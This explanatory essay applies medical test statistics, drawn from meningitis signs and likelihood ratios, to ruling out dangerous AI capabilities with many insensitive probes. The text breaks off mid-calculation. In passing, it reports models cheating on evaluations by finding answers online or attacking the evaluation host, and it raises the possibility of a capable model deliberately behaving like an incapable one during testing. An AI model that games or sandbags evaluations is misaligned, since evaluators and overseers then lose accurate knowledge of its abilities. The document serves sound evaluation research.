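# Ruling out dangerous AI capabilities with specific but insensitive tests

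## What does it take for a negative test to rule something out?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help. AI companies and some governments test new models for such abilities. When a model fails a test, how strongly the result suggests that it lacks the ability depends on how often the test detects the ability in models that have it. Some tests are specific but insensitive, which means that they rarely give a false alarm but miss the ability in most models that have it.

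Doctors have used specific but insensitive tests, such as certain bedside signs of meningitis, for much longer than AI evaluators have. Medical statistics has exact terms for how much a test result should change someone's mind, and these terms apply to AI models with little change.

### Reading a single test

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, start with the simplest case, a test that sorts patients into two groups by the presence or absence of a sign. Their example compares liver scans with the correct diagnosis, which came from necropsy, biopsy or surgical inspection. These methods are the reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth, and a cheaper test is judged against them. Crossing the scan results with the correct diagnoses gives a table with four cells.

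Suppose that 200 patients take some test, and that a reference standard shows 100 of them to be ill. The numbers are invented.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Test negative | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who test negative, here 99 out of 100, or 99%. Each is calculated from the numbers in a single column of the table.

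A doctor knows a patient's test result, which is the row of the table, but not whether the patient is ill, which is the column. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) object to sensitivity and specificity on this ground in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing*. Those measures give the chance of a result in someone with or without the condition, whereas a diagnosis needs the chance of the condition in someone with that result, which the predictive values supply. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that come from ill patients, 20 out of 21, or 95%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that come from healthy patients, 99 out of 179, or 55%. The other 45% is the residual probability, the chance that a patient with a negative result is ill.

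Predictive values depend on who takes the test. Half of these patients were ill, so the base rate, the probability of illness before testing, was 50%, and with a different base rate the same test would have different predictive values. Likelihood ratios separate the test from the mix of patients. They compare how often a result turns up among the ill and among the healthy:

- positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.20 / 0.01 = 20
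- negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81

Each ratio multiplies the odds of illness. Before the test, the odds were 100 to 100, or 1. A positive result raises them to 20, a probability of 95%. A negative result lowers them to 0.81, a probability of 45%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

A common rule of thumb, found in the review *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology*, counts a positive ratio above 10 or a negative ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence. The invented test's positive ratio is well above 10, but its negative ratio is 0.81. Eliminating every false alarm would raise its specificity to the maximum of 1 but lower the negative ratio only to 0.80. To get a negative ratio below 0.1, a test has to miss fewer than one ill patient in ten.

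### SpPIn and SnNOut

Medical teaching summarizes this in two mnemonics. SpPIn stands for "specific, positive, rules in" and SnNOut for "sensitive, negative, rules out". The table shows why SpPIn works. Only one healthy patient is in the positive row, so nearly everyone in that row is ill. SnNOut applies if 99 of the 100 ill patients and 80 of the 100 healthy ones test positive instead. The negative row then holds one ill patient and 20 healthy ones, so the residual probability is 1 in 21, a little under 5%. Most healthy people get a false alarm from this test, but a negative result is still good evidence against illness because ill people almost never get one.

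The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine uses the visible pulse in the veins of the retina to teach SnNOut. In the study it cites, the pulse was absent in all 43 patients with high pressure inside the skull and present in 128 of 146 people with normal pressure. As a test for high pressure, a missing pulse therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 88%, so a doctor who sees the pulse can supposedly rule out high pressure.

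Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004), in *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with "SpPIn" and "SnNOut"*, re-examined the studies behind several such claims and found many of them weaker than presented. The retinal study compared patients who had confirmed high pressure with people whom nobody suspected of it. This comparison leaves out the mild and borderline cases that a test is most likely to get wrong, so it can exaggerate both sensitivity and specificity. The sample was also small. A test that misses nearly 7% of cases would show no misses among 43 patients about one time in twenty.

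Their other objection is that each mnemonic uses only sensitivity or only specificity, while each likelihood ratio depends on both. One website listed the clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease as a SnNOut test because their sensitivity is 93%. But their specificity is only 23%, so the negative likelihood ratio is 0.07 / 0.23, or about 0.3. In the population under study, a patient with a negative result still had a 25% chance of having the disease.

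SpPIn can fail in the same way. As a sign of heart failure, a third heart sound has a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 24%, similar to the invented test above. Pewsner and colleagues put its positive likelihood ratio at 18. In general practice, where 16% of the patients in the study had heart failure, hearing the sound raised the probability to 77%, which they considered too low to settle the diagnosis. On the same figures, its absence would lower the probability only from 16% to about 13%.

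How low the residual probability must be for a negative result to rule something out depends on how much harm a miss would do. Pewsner and colleagues discuss two tests that both left a residual probability of about 3%. The first looked for small amounts of protein in the urine of diabetic men, and they accepted 3% as a rule-out since guidelines recommend testing diabetic patients regularly anyway. The second looked for fluid in the abdomen, which often accompanies serious disease, and they thought 3% was too high and wanted an ultrasound scan. For severe harm from AI, the acceptable residual probability should presumably be low.

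### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

Capability evaluations "focus on what AI systems can and cannot do" (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). An evaluator gives a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, along with instructions, software tools and a limit on computing, and then scores what the model does. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance, from the wording of the prompt to extra training. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could do severe harm. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluation from impact evaluation, which studies what happens once people use a model in the real world.

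Both developers and outside organisations test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in its first two years or so, including their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the private evaluator Irregular, describes tests of an OpenAI model on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

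The results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model, and sometimes about how the developer may use it internally. Usually the decision depends on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks of every severity level on them, without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

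OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level, though it had not shown that Astra was over the threshold. That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to tighten security and pause any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Firmer evidence came in September, when SecurityWeek reported that Astra had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own and had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox, and that OpenAI's classification of the model required additional safeguards before release. A rule-out in August would have spared OpenAI the first measures, but a mistaken one would have left a very capable model under weaker controls.

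The medical table can be applied to AI by putting capable models in the place of ill patients. A model is capable if it is at or above the capability threshold, whatever the tests show. Sensitivity is then the share of capable models that test positive, and specificity is the share of models below the threshold that test negative. The table's cells are harder to fill in for AI, which has nothing comparable to medicine's thousands of patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

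### Success proves more than failure

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this shows that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. The seven failed attempts don't weaken that finding. But if AISI had run the exercise only once, it would probably have recorded a failure, even though the model had the ability.

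Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do but a failure sets no upper bound, because better tools, further training or a different way of working with the model might turn it into a success. They cite a low score that reflected the set-up more than the model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one test. When researchers on a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

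Mythos Preview's results on a second network, Cooling Tower, are less clear-cut. The network simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, and in April the model could not complete it. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The April failure therefore did not rule out success by later versions of Mythos Preview, though the later success does not prove that the April version could have completed the network, because the model had changed.

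Successes also need checking, because a model can appear to complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, such as by finding the answer online or attacking the computer that runs the evaluation. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that every model it examined tried this at least some of the time, and AISI staff read through the records of each published evaluation to make sure that cheating has not inflated the score. A test's specificity depends partly on this checking, after which a single success is strong evidence that the model has the capability.

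Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the asymmetry by comparing two hypotheses, that a model can produce some harmful output under some method of elicitation, and that it cannot under any. If the test has a false-positive probability of 1%, one reproduced success multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 100. If even a capable model would produce the output only very rarely, a failure to elicit the output leaves those odds roughly unchanged.

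Kaur still treats failures as evidence, and their strength is given by the negative likelihood ratio from the medical table. Suppose a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One negative result then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If the procedure also draws harmful output from 90% of safe models, the ratio is 1 and a negative result does not change the odds. The Alzheimer's criteria have the same problem in a milder form.

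Barnett and Thiergart would accept the arithmetic but dispute the 90% sensitivity. They hold that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the best a model can do, and without one nobody knows what sensitivity to put into the formula. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. Only the abilities that people can draw out of a model matter in that case, so evaluators who are better at this than any attacker could be reassured if they fail to draw out a dangerous ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds the condition that the model cooperates, since a model that has the ability could behave in a test exactly like one that lacks it.

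A test is also less likely to miss a model that is far above the threshold than one just above it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported on a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A test like this would hardly ever miss a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, but it could easily miss one that is only just capable, much as a medical test can miss mild cases. Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it is not as capable as Astra, but weaker evidence that it could never break into such a network.

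Demanding exercises like these take a lot of computing and staff time. A probe, which is a single quick test for a dangerous capability, takes far less of both but may miss most models that have the capability. If a probe is as insensitive as the invented medical test, one negative result would lower a 50% probability that a model has the capability only to 45%, which is too small a drop to rule it out. But evaluators can run dozens of probes. Can many negative results together rule out the capability?

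## What do the meningitis signs actually show?

Meningitis is an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. In *Does This Adult Patient Have Acute Meningitis?*, Attia, Hatala and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence on bedside examination and advised doctors that the absence of fever, neck stiffness and altered mental status "virtually eliminates" the diagnosis. They also advised that Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs "appear to have low sensitivity but high specificity". These are two different groups of signs, and the specific ones are not the ones that help to rule the disease out. The advice is therefore not an example of ruling out a disease with several specific but insensitive signs.

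Lumbar puncture is the reference standard for diagnosing meningitis. A doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle in the lower back, and a laboratory counts the white blood cells in it and looks for bacteria and viruses. The procedure is invasive, so doctors would like to avoid it in patients who don't need it.

### Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs

Both signs come from the same reflex. Inflammation makes stretching the spinal nerve roots painful, so the body resists movements that pull on them. To test for Kernig's sign, a doctor lays the patient flat, bends the hip to a right angle and tries to straighten the knee. The sign is present if the leg resists or the movement hurts the lower back or the back of the thigh. To test for Brudzinski's sign, the doctor bends the patient's neck forward and checks whether the hips and knees bend too.

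Vladimir Kernig published his sign in 1884, and Josef Brudzinski published his in 1909. Of Brudzinski's 42 patients, half of whom had tuberculous meningitis, 97% had Brudzinski's sign and 57% had Kernig's. Doctors kept using both signs for most of a century with very little new evidence.

*The Diagnostic Accuracy of Kernig’s Sign, Brudzinski’s Sign, and Nuchal Rigidity* (Thomas, Hasbun and colleagues, 2002) reports on 297 adults who came to a Yale emergency department with symptoms that warranted a lumbar puncture. Doctors recorded the signs before the puncture, so its result could not influence the examination. Eighty patients had meningitis, which the study defined as a white-cell count of six or more in the spinal fluid.

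| Sign | Present, with meningitis | Present, without meningitis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernig's | 3 of 66 | 8 of 171 | 5% | 95% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Brudzinski's | 3 of 66 | 8 of 170 | 5% | 95% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Neck rigidity | 24 of 80 | 69 of 217 | 30% | 68% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Any of the three | – | – | 30% | 67% | 0.92 | 1.04 |

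The totals for Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs are smaller because doctors did not test every patient for them. Finding either sign barely changed the probability of meningitis. Of the 11 patients with Kernig's sign, 3 (27%) had meningitis, the same percentage as in the whole group. The absence of Kernig's sign was just as uninformative, since 28% of the patients without it had meningitis.

### Specific only because rare

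Thomas and colleagues point out that the signs' specificity was high, at 95%, only because so few patients had them. About 5% of the patients with meningitis had the signs, and so did about 5% of the patients without it, so a positive result was little evidence of meningitis. A doctor could get the same sensitivity and specificity by ignoring the patient, rolling a 20-sided die, and declaring the sign present on a 1.

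The positive likelihood ratio is 1 whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. Such a test is worthless, even if one of the two numbers is high. For example, a test that is never positive has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero. By contrast, the invented medical test had a positive likelihood ratio of 20.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake. If no model has ever passed a probe, the probe has produced no false alarms, whatever it measures. The challenges in Irregular's top category, which neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved, have perfect specificity so far, but that alone gives no reason to think a capable model would solve them.

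Combining the three signs didn't help the Yale doctors either. When Thomas and colleagues counted any of the signs as a positive result, sensitivity was 30%, the same as for neck rigidity alone. This suggests that the few meningitis patients with Kernig's or Brudzinski's sign also had rigid necks. The two extra signs added a few false alarms, and the negative likelihood ratio rose from 1.02 to 1.04. Taken literally, this means that having none of the three signs made meningitis very slightly more likely, but the difference is too small to mean anything.

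Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs also overlapped. Four patients had both, seven had only Kernig's and seven had only Brudzinski's. Four is about eight times the number expected if the signs were unrelated (11 × 11 / 237 ≈ 0.5). Thomas and colleagues nevertheless considered the overlap minimal and took it as evidence that doctors had judged each sign separately.

Other researchers have found the signs more informative. Ala, Rahmani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of Neck stiffness, Kernig, Brudzinski, and Jolt Accentuation of Headache Signs*, examined 120 patients with suspected meningitis. Both signs were significantly more common in the 45 who had it than in the rest. In a Japanese study that Attia and colleagues reviewed, Kernig's sign was present in 9% of 34 patients with raised white-cell counts and in none of the 20 others. The lack of false alarms in that study is only weak evidence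 of high specificity, because a sign with a 9% false-alarm rate would produce none in 20 patients about one time in six. *From Brudzinski to Jamil*, a 2025 review, still describes both signs as highly specific and as strong supporting evidence when present.

The Yale study may also have underestimated how accurate the signs are. Thomas and colleagues gave the doctors no instructions on how to test for the signs, in order to reflect ordinary practice, and 83% of the doctors were interns or residents. A stiff neck is also one of the symptoms that lead doctors to order a lumbar puncture, so the study probably included many people with stiff necks but no meningitis, which would make neck rigidity look less specific than it is among patients in general.

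The disagreement matters mostly for what a doctor should conclude from finding one of the signs, and much less for ruling meningitis out. In the Japanese figures, Kernig's sign has perfect specificity, but its negative likelihood ratio is still 0.91. An American chart review that Thomas and colleagues cite found a sensitivity of 39% for Brudzinski's sign, but only 36 patients had the test, and some doctors may have done it after seeing the lumbar puncture result. Even that sensitivity, combined with perfect specificity, would lower the ratio only to 0.61.

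### Fever, neck stiffness and altered mental status

Attia and colleagues' advice on ruling out meningitis relies on the classic triad of fever, neck stiffness and altered mental status (anything from confusion to coma). In their pooled data from ten studies, covering 845 episodes of meningitis, 85% of patients had fever, 70% had neck stiffness and 67% had altered mental status. None of these signs is sensitive enough to rule out meningitis alone, but each is much more common than Kernig's sign, which was present in one in twenty patients with meningitis at Yale.

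The triad's signs also have partly different causes, so a patient can easily have one without another. Fever comes from the infection in the body as a whole, neck stiffness from the inflamed membranes, and altered mental status mainly from rising pressure inside the skull. Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs have the same cause as neck stiffness, which may be why they added so little to it.

How well the triad works depends on how a doctor combines the signs. All three were present in only 46% of patients in the pooled data. *Clinical features and prognostic factors in adults with bacterial meningitis* (2004), a Dutch study of 696 episodes, found all three in 44%. A doctor who waited for the full triad would miss more than half of cases. In 95% of the Dutch episodes, though, the patient had at least two of four signs, the triad plus headache. Attia and colleagues found two studies that counted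 patients with at least one of the three triad signs, and the share was 99% to 100%. Their rule-out treats any one of these signs as a positive result, so it is negative only if all three are absent.

If the signs occurred independently in patients with meningitis, the pooled figures would predict nearly the same result. Fever is absent in 15% of patients, neck stiffness in 30% and altered mental status in 33%:

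combined sensitivity = 1 − 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

This match does not prove that the signs are independent. The pooled figures come from a mix of studies, some of which included viral meningitis, while the 99% to 100% range comes from two studies of bacterial meningitis, in which each sign was mostly more common. If the signs were independent, the figures from those two studies would imply that only 0.1% to 0.2% of patients had none of them. If the true share was 1%, which the reported range allows, the triad missed at least five times as many patients as independence predicts. The number of missed patients is what matters for a rule-out, and it can differ this much even between sensitivities as close as 99% and 99.8%.

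The data also have problems. Nine of the ten studies were reviews of old hospital charts, and they included no patients without meningitis for comparison. Attia and colleagues warn that the sensitivities may be too high, because some doctors may have examined the patient after learning the result of the lumbar puncture. Mild cases may be missing from the data, because a patient without fever, a stiff neck or confusion is less likely to get the puncture that would confirm the disease.

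Without a comparison group, nobody can calculate the triad's specificity or its negative likelihood ratio from these charts. In the Japanese study, fever alone had a specificity of 45%, and counting either of the other two signs as a positive result too can only lower that. If the combined sensitivity really is 99%, low specificity hardly matters, because the negative likelihood ratio is about 0.02 at a specificity of 45% and still only 0.1 at a specificity of 10%. But if the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 10%, the ratio is 1, so the absence of all three signs doesn't change the probability of meningitis.

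Attia and colleagues recommend this kind of rule-out only for low-risk patients. They describe a 30-year-old man with chills who complains of a stiff neck but has no fever, thinks clearly and can bend his neck fully. If turning his head quickly did not worsen any headache he had, they would be satisfied that he did not have meningitis. They think high-risk patients often need a lumbar puncture straight away.

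### The triad in the Yale patients

Thomas and colleagues did not report how many of their patients had none of the triad's signs, but a minimum follows from their counts. Of the 80 patients with meningitis:

- 34 had a measured temperature above 38°C
- 24 had a rigid neck
- 8 scored below 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15

These numbers add up to 66. Even if no patient had more than one sign, 14 of the 80 had none of them. The combined sensitivity was therefore at most 66 out of 80, or 82.5%, well short of 99%.

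The counts also limit how reassuring the absence of all three signs could have been. Among the 217 patients without meningitis, 112 had the same fever, so at most 105 had no sign. In the best case for ruling out meningitis, 14 patients with it and 105 without it had none of the three signs, so the probability of meningitis in this group would be 12%, compared with 27% for all the patients. Few doctors would send someone home at that probability without further tests, at least if the meningitis might be bacterial.

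This calculation is not in the study, and it doesn't refute Attia and colleagues, because it uses narrower definitions of the signs. When asked about their symptoms, 55 of 78 patients with meningitis reported a fever and 38 of 79 reported a stiff neck. If these reports replace the measured signs, the total is more than 80, so every patient could have had at least one sign. A person can also be mildly confused and still score 13 or more on the coma scale.

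The patients also differed. Only 3 of the 80 had bacterial meningitis confirmed by spinal fluid culture, while the studies behind the 99% to 100% covered only bacterial cases. Seventeen of the 80 had weakened immune systems, and Attia and colleagues had excluded studies limited to such patients. The Yale figures are best read as a reason not to apply the 99% to people with milder or different disease, or to more strictly defined signs.

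### Sensitivity depends on severity

Neck rigidity shows the effect of severity most clearly. Thomas and colleagues recalculated its sensitivity for patients with higher white-cell counts, which indicate more inflammation.

| White-cell count | Patients with meningitis | With neck rigidity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 100 or more | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| 1,000 or more | 4 | 4 | 100% |

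The 30% is an average over mostly mild cases. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the 51 mildest cases, with counts below 100. Only 9 of these patients (18%) had a rigid neck, compared with 32% of the patients without meningitis. This low rate in the mildest cases is why neck rigidity looked useless in the group as a whole.

The 100% figure comes from only four patients. A sign that misses half of severe cases would still appear in all four about one time in 16. White-cell count is also an imperfect measure of danger. Two of the three patients with confirmed bacterial meningitis had counts below 1,000, and neither of those two had a rigid neck.

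The sensitivity of Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs did not improve in the same way. Among the four patients with the highest counts, none had Kernig's sign and one had Brudzinski's. Severity may still explain part of the gap between the 97% sensitivity that Brudzinski reported for his own sign in 1909 and the 5% found at Yale. As Thomas and colleagues note, the early figures came from patients with severe bacterial or tuberculous meningitis.

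Severity also undermines the assumption that the three signs are independent, because mild or early disease may cause no fever, no stiff neck and no confusion. Multiplying the signs' individual miss rates therefore underestimates the share of meningitis patients who have none of them.

The same problem affects any sensitivity figure for an AI screen. An evaluator could measure a sensitivity close to 100% on models far above the capability threshold, even if the screen misses most models just above it. A rule-out matters most for the models just above the threshold, because a much stronger model's ability would probably be noticed in some other way.

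### What current guidelines allow

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, looked at the signs again in its *Evidence review for symptoms and signs associated with bacterial meningitis* (2024), part of an update to its meningitis advice. The review covers 16 studies, and the committee rated most of the evidence as low or very low quality. The committee left Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs out of its recommendations because it judged that they are very hard to elicit, that they date from a time before antibiotics, when patients arrived after several days of illness, and that including them would draw attention away from more helpful signs.

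The Yale results show a weakness in the review's grading scale. NICE rated a specificity of 90% or more as "very useful" and graded sensitivity separately. Kernig's sign had a specificity of 95% at Yale, so it would get the top grade on that scale, even though finding the sign gave the doctors no information about whether a patient had meningitis.

In the review, a combined test that counted as positive if a patient had altered mental status, seizures, shock or any of certain other neurological problems had a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%. But the study behind this result compared adults known to have bacterial meningitis with adults known to have viral meningitis. It is evidence about how well the test distinguishes the two diseases, and provides little evidence about whether a patient with a headache has either. Like the study of the retinal pulse, it may also overstate accuracy.

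NICE's guideline *Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease* (2024) tells doctors to strongly suspect bacterial meningitis in anyone who has fever, headache, neck stiffness and altered consciousness together. The committee emphasised that doctors should not rule the disease out just because a patient lacks one or more of the four. It did not separately discuss patients who have none, or give a rule for clearing them. The guideline also warns that early symptoms can be vague, particularly in young babies and older adults. It tells doctors who send someone home after an assessment to ask them to come back if new symptoms develop or existing ones get worse.

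WHO (2025) recommends a lumbar puncture as soon as possible for anyone with suspected acute meningitis, unless there is a specific reason to delay it. Its recommendations on diagnosis include no bedside method for ruling out the disease. According to its guidelines, no single spinal-fluid measurement, such as the white-cell count or the protein level, can confirm or exclude meningitis on its own, and neither can the blood tests it considered.

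Both organisations are more cautious than Attia and colleagues were in 1999. The evidence for the triad is still limited, and a missed case can be fatal. In the Dutch study, 21% of patients with bacterial meningitis died, even though they were in hospital and had been diagnosed.

### Which signs a screen should resemble

A set of AI probes that resembled Kernig's and Brudzinski's signs would be almost useless for ruling out a dangerous capability. Nearly every model would test negative, whether or not it had the capability, so many negative results would look reassuring but hardly change the odds that a model had it. If the probes all depended on the same skill, using more of them would add little, as with adding the two signs to neck rigidity.

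The triad is a better model, though its 99% figure comes from severe disease and imperfect records. Each probe would have to be a task that most models with the capability complete, including those just over the threshold. The probes would also need to differ enough that a capable model that fails one usually passes another, and evaluators would have to count a pass on any probe as a positive result for the whole screen.

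Such probes would not be very specific. Many AI models below the threshold would pass at least one easy probe, just as more than half of the patients without raised white-cell counts in the Japanese study had a fever. Evaluators could accept this if a positive screen led only to a more demanding test, such as a long exercise on a simulated company network, much as doctors follow up a fever and a stiff neck with a lumbar puncture.

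## How much does combining insensitive tests help?

An evaluator who combines several probes of a model into one screen needs a rule for mixed results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple ones. The any-positive rule counts the screen as positive if at least one probe is positive, while the all-positive rule requires every probe to be positive.

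The any-positive rule catches more of the capable models but raises more false alarms, and the all-positive rule does the opposite. Ruling out a capability requires the any-positive rule, as with the meningitis triad, because that rule misses a capable model only if the model fails every probe.

### If the probes miss independently

A capable model fails a probe of sensitivity s with probability 1 − s. Suppose that capable models that fail one probe are no more likely than other capable models to fail the next. The chance of failing all the probes is then the product of the separate chances, and the screen catches the rest:

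combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Two probes that each catch 30% of capable models would together catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Under the all-positive rule they would catch only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

False alarms accumulate too. A model below the threshold gets a negative screen only if it avoids a false alarm on every probe. If false alarms are also independent:

combined specificity = specificity₁ × specificity₂ × … × specificityₙ

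The table shows how many probes a screen needs to reach a combined sensitivity of 95%, and its combined specificity with that many probes.

| Sensitivity of each probe | Probes needed | Combined specificity if each has 95% | If each has 99% | If each has 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| 10% | 29 | 23% | 75% | 97% |
| 20% | 14 | 49% | 87% | 99% |
| 30% | 9 | 63% | 91% | 99% |
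| 50% | 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |

Raising the target to 99% takes roughly half as many probes again, such as 90 at a sensitivity of 5% and 13 at 30%.

In the first row, small differences in specificity determine whether the screen is useful. If each probe has a specificity of 95%, the 59 probes together catch 95% of capable models but also raise a false alarm on 95% of the others. Adding more probes would not help, because each one has a negative likelihood ratio of 1, like Kernig's sign at Yale. The ratios of independent probes multiply, so the product stays at 1.

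With a specificity of 99%, each probe has a ratio of 0.96. Alone, this is weak evidence, but the product of 59 such ratios is 0.09, which counts as strong evidence by the usual rule of thumb. At 99.9%, the product is 0.05. Many specific but insensitive tests can therefore rule something out in principle, if they are very specific and their misses are independent. At 99% specificity, however, 45 of every 100 models below the threshold set off a false alarm and need a longer test.

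### Limits that hold without independence

Almost all of that improvement comes from assuming the probes are independent. Without that assumption, the probes' sensitivities give only a range for the screen's sensitivity. The screen catches at least as many capable models as its most sensitive probe, because passing any one probe makes the screen positive. Its sensitivity is at most the sum of the probes' sensitivities, capped at 100%, and it reaches the sum only if no capable model passes more than one probe.

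Two probes with 30% sensitivity each can have a combined sensitivity anywhere from 30% to 60%. For nine such probes the range is 30% to 100%, and for 59 probes with 5% sensitivity each it is 5% to 100%. The individual sensitivities alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether a large screen is excellent or nearly useless.

The same limits are more helpful for false alarms. If each of 59 probes raises a false alarm on 0.1% of models below the threshold, the whole screen raises one on at most 5.9% of them, however the false alarms overlap. An evaluator can therefore guarantee a combined specificity of at least 94% without assuming that the probes are independent. Without that assumption, the evaluator can guarantee only that the combined sensitivity is at least that of the most sensitive probe.

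Where two probes fall within the range depends on how often the same models pass both. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) describes this with a model that Vacek published in 1985. It adds a covariance term, c, to the product that independence would give:

probability that a capable model passes both = s₁ × s₂ + c

A model that fails both must then also be more common by c, which comes straight off the combined sensitivity. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, uses the resulting formula:

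combined sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) + c]

If c is zero, the probes are independent. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the largest possible value of c as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. For two probes with 30% sensitivity, that is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. At this value the probes catch exactly the same models, and their combined sensitivity is 0.51 − 0.21, or 30%. The lowest possible value is −0.09, at which the probes never catch the same model and their combined sensitivity is 60%.

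When c is 0.105, half its upper limit, the pair catches 40.5% of capable models. The second probe catches only 15% of the capable models that the first one missed, compared with 30% of all capable models. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern in medicine, where if two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the people the first one missed. Under the any-positive rule, the second test can make a difference only for those people.

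Medical researchers still often assume that tests are independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, they do this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other.

### Dependence among capable models

The covariance in these formulas concerns capable models only. An evaluator might try to estimate it by checking how strongly the scores on two probes correlate across all the models tested, but that correlation can be misleading. Suppose that 100 models take probes A and B, with these invented results:

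| | Passes B | Fails B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes A | 32 | 8 |
| Fails A | 8 | 52 |

The two probes could miss capable models independently, even though their correlation of 0.67 makes them look largely redundant. Suppose that 50 of the models are capable and that none of the others passes either probe. Each probe then catches 40 of the 50 capable models (80%), and the two together miss only 2 (4%), exactly as we would expect if their misses were independent (0.2 × 0.2). The whole correlation arises because capable models usually pass and the others never do.

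Now suppose that 80 of the models are capable. With the same scores, each probe catches half of the capable models, and both miss 32 of the 80, or 40%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 25%. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the scores alone, because the situations differ only in how many of the 52 models that failed both probes are capable.

Statisticians therefore treat people with the disease and people without it separately. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026), for example, uses a covariance for each group. The two covariances have opposite effects on a screen that flags anyone with at least one positive test. If false alarms tend to fall on the same healthy people, fewer people get one and the combined specificity rises, but if misses tend to fall on the same ill people, the combined sensitivity drops.

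*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives two reasons why tests might agree more often than expected by chance among people who are ill. The tests may have a similar biological basis, or they may all be more sensitive to severe cases. Both reasons are familiar from the meningitis signs. Tests can also disagree more often than expected by chance if each detects a different subgroup of patients.

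### Nine probes with a shared blind spot

A screen might combine nine probes, each with 30% sensitivity and perfect specificity. If the probes miss independently, the probability that all nine miss a capable model is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. The screen then has a sensitivity of about 96% and a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.04.

Suppose instead that one capable model in five is invisible to all nine probes, perhaps because every probe gives the model the same inadequate tools. This is a common-cause miss, one cause that makes several probes miss the same capable model. Each probe still catches 30% of all capable models, so it must catch 37.5% of the visible ones (0.30 / 0.80) and miss 62.5% of them. If its misses among the visible models are independent:

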